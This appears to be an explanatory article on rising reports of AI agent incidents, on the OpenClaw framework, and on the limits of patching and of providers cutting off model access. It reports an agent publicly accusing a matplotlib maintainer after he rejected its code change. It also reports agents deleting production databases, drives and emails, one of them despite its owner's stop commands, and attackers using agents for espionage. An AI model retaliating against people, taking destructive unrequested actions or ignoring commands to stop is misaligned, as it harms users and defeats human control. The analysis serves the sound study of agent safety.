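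The only incident with a score of 8 involved matplotlib, a widely used Python library. An agent proposed a change to the library's code. After the volunteer Scott Shambaugh rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. The owner later shared the agent's system prompt, which contained no instruction to behave like this.

### Why the number of incidents rose

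Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, an increase of 4.9 times. They compared this with two other trends:

| | First month | Last month | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9× |
| Posts that passed the loose filter | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7× |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3× |

The 4.9-fold increase is the product of two smaller ones. The filter passed 1.7 times as many posts, and the share of those posts that counted as incidents rose about 2.9-fold, from 0.21% to 0.60%. More talk about the subject can explain the first increase but not the second.

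Growing use of agents could explain much of a rise in reported agent incidents relative to general complaints about AI. A chatbot can only write something misleading, but an agent can delete files, which makes a more striking screenshot. If agents misbehave in one run out of 10,000 and the number of runs triples, incidents would also triple, even though no agent had become more likely to misbehave. Total complaints about AI might hardly change, because people who run agents are a small fraction of those who complain.

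OpenClaw appeared in November, during the five-month study, and boomed in January, before the study's last month began. Several more capable models and coding agents also came out during the study. After a few screenshots went viral, other users may have become more likely to notice similar behaviour and post it with proper evidence.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge these explanations and don't claim to have measured agents' propensity to scheme. Their statistical tests show that the rise in reports is very unlikely to be chance, but not what caused it. To separate the effects of more use and worse behaviour, researchers would need the number of agent runs each month, which mostly only model providers have.

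It is also hard to tell from a screenshot whether an agent was scheming or malfunctioning. One OpenClaw agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its owner repeatedly told it to stop. The model may have ignored the commands, or the framework may not have passed them on in time. The agent's trajectory could show which happened, but people seldom post trajectories.

### Serious incidents with closed agents

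Most of the study's evidence isn't specific to open frameworks. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list 26 separate examples by type of behaviour. They name OpenClaw in two and Claude, Gemini, Grok or an OpenAI product in another 13, but don't identify the software in most of the rest. They chose these examples as illustrations, so the list doesn't show what share of incidents each product caused.

Some of the worst damage came from closed products:

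- Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, decided to delete and recreate an environment it was working in, which led to a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business.
- Anthropic's Claude Code ran a command that destroyed a whole production system, including a database with two and a half years of students' work.
- Google's Antigravity misread a request to clear a cache and deleted everything on a user's drive, including years of photographs.

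All three may well have been mistakes rather than scheming, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out about the more severe cases. Attackers have also deliberately used closed agents. Liu and colleagues mention GTG-1002, a state-sponsored spying campaign in which Claude Code carried out 80–90% of the tactical work on its own. OpenAI's agents were probably also behind the July attack on Hugging Face.

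These cases show that closed agents can cause serious harm too. They don't show whether open or closed agents are safer, because closed coding agents may have many more users or more access to valuable systems. A fair comparison would need the rate of serious incidents per run for each kind, with the same sort of work and the same permissions, and nobody has published that.

### Updating copies that are already installed

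Open and closed agents differ most clearly in what happens after somebody finds a fault. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can change it for every customer at once. Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite Replit, which had to update its coding agent after a widely discussed incident.

According to Claw Times, OpenClaw has no central kill switch and no way to patch every copy, so each owner has to install updates separately. The project can remove a malicious skill from ClawHub, but not from the computers of people who have already installed it.

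Installed copies can still become safer if their owners update them, close a port or switch the agent off. CyberDesserts attributes the fall it reports partly to such changes after the February warnings. But closing a port mainly removes a copy from public view. The agent keeps the same skills and permissions, and can still read a malicious email.

Developers could make open frameworks easier to update. Moltbook's operators changed how thousands of agents behaved by editing a file that the agents downloaded regularly, and a framework could fetch urgent security notices in the same way. The channel for these notices would need strong protection, since anyone who took it over could send instructions to every agent. Because the code is open, owners could delete the feature, though most probably wouldn't bother.

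### Cutting off the model

A company that provides a closed model also has some power over open agents that use it. If OpenAI or Anthropic stops answering an account's requests, an agent that depends on that account can't decide on its next step. This works on every version of OpenClaw, including unpatched copies. A LessWrong commenter relied on the same power in 2023 when imagining a survivable accident with a future Auto-GPT.

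The provider has to notice the problem first. It receives the context that the framework sends, so it can see more than a company watching its own network, where an agent's email looks like its owner's. But a request to forward a file may be legitimate, and the provider often can't tell who gave the instruction. Attackers can also use stolen access keys. Kasabji reports that a researcher found Anthropic keys on exposed OpenClaw instances. Cancelling a stolen key stops the attacker from using it, but also stops the owner's agent until the owner replaces the key.

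Even if a model provider cuts off an agent's owner, the effect may not last long. Wang, Ba and colleagues list GPT-5, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen among the models that OpenClaw can use. An owner can switch providers by changing a setting, and the framework can switch to a fallback model automatically when the first fails. To stop a determined owner, several competing companies would have to recognise the same person and refuse service.

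Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it without a provider. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. On that estimate, if a new closed model makes some harmful task possible, its provider can refuse to help with it, but about four months later people can do the same task with an open-weight model that nobody can switch off.

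The control may last somewhat longer. The most capable open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through a hosting company, which can also refuse service. But an organised criminal group or a government can afford its own machines. The four-month gap is an average over general ability, and the gap for a particular skill, such as breaking into networks, could be much shorter or longer.

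Four months is a useful length of time on OpenClaw's timeline. A four-month period starting on 26 January would have ended in late May. By then the project had published hundreds of advisories, and researchers had audited its marketplace and completed the first studies of its behaviour. NIST had only recently finished collecting comments.

However, a cut-off protects much less against the harms people have recorded with OpenClaw. An agent doesn't need the newest model to delete an inbox or forward a password, and the open-weight models of early 2026 could already do both.
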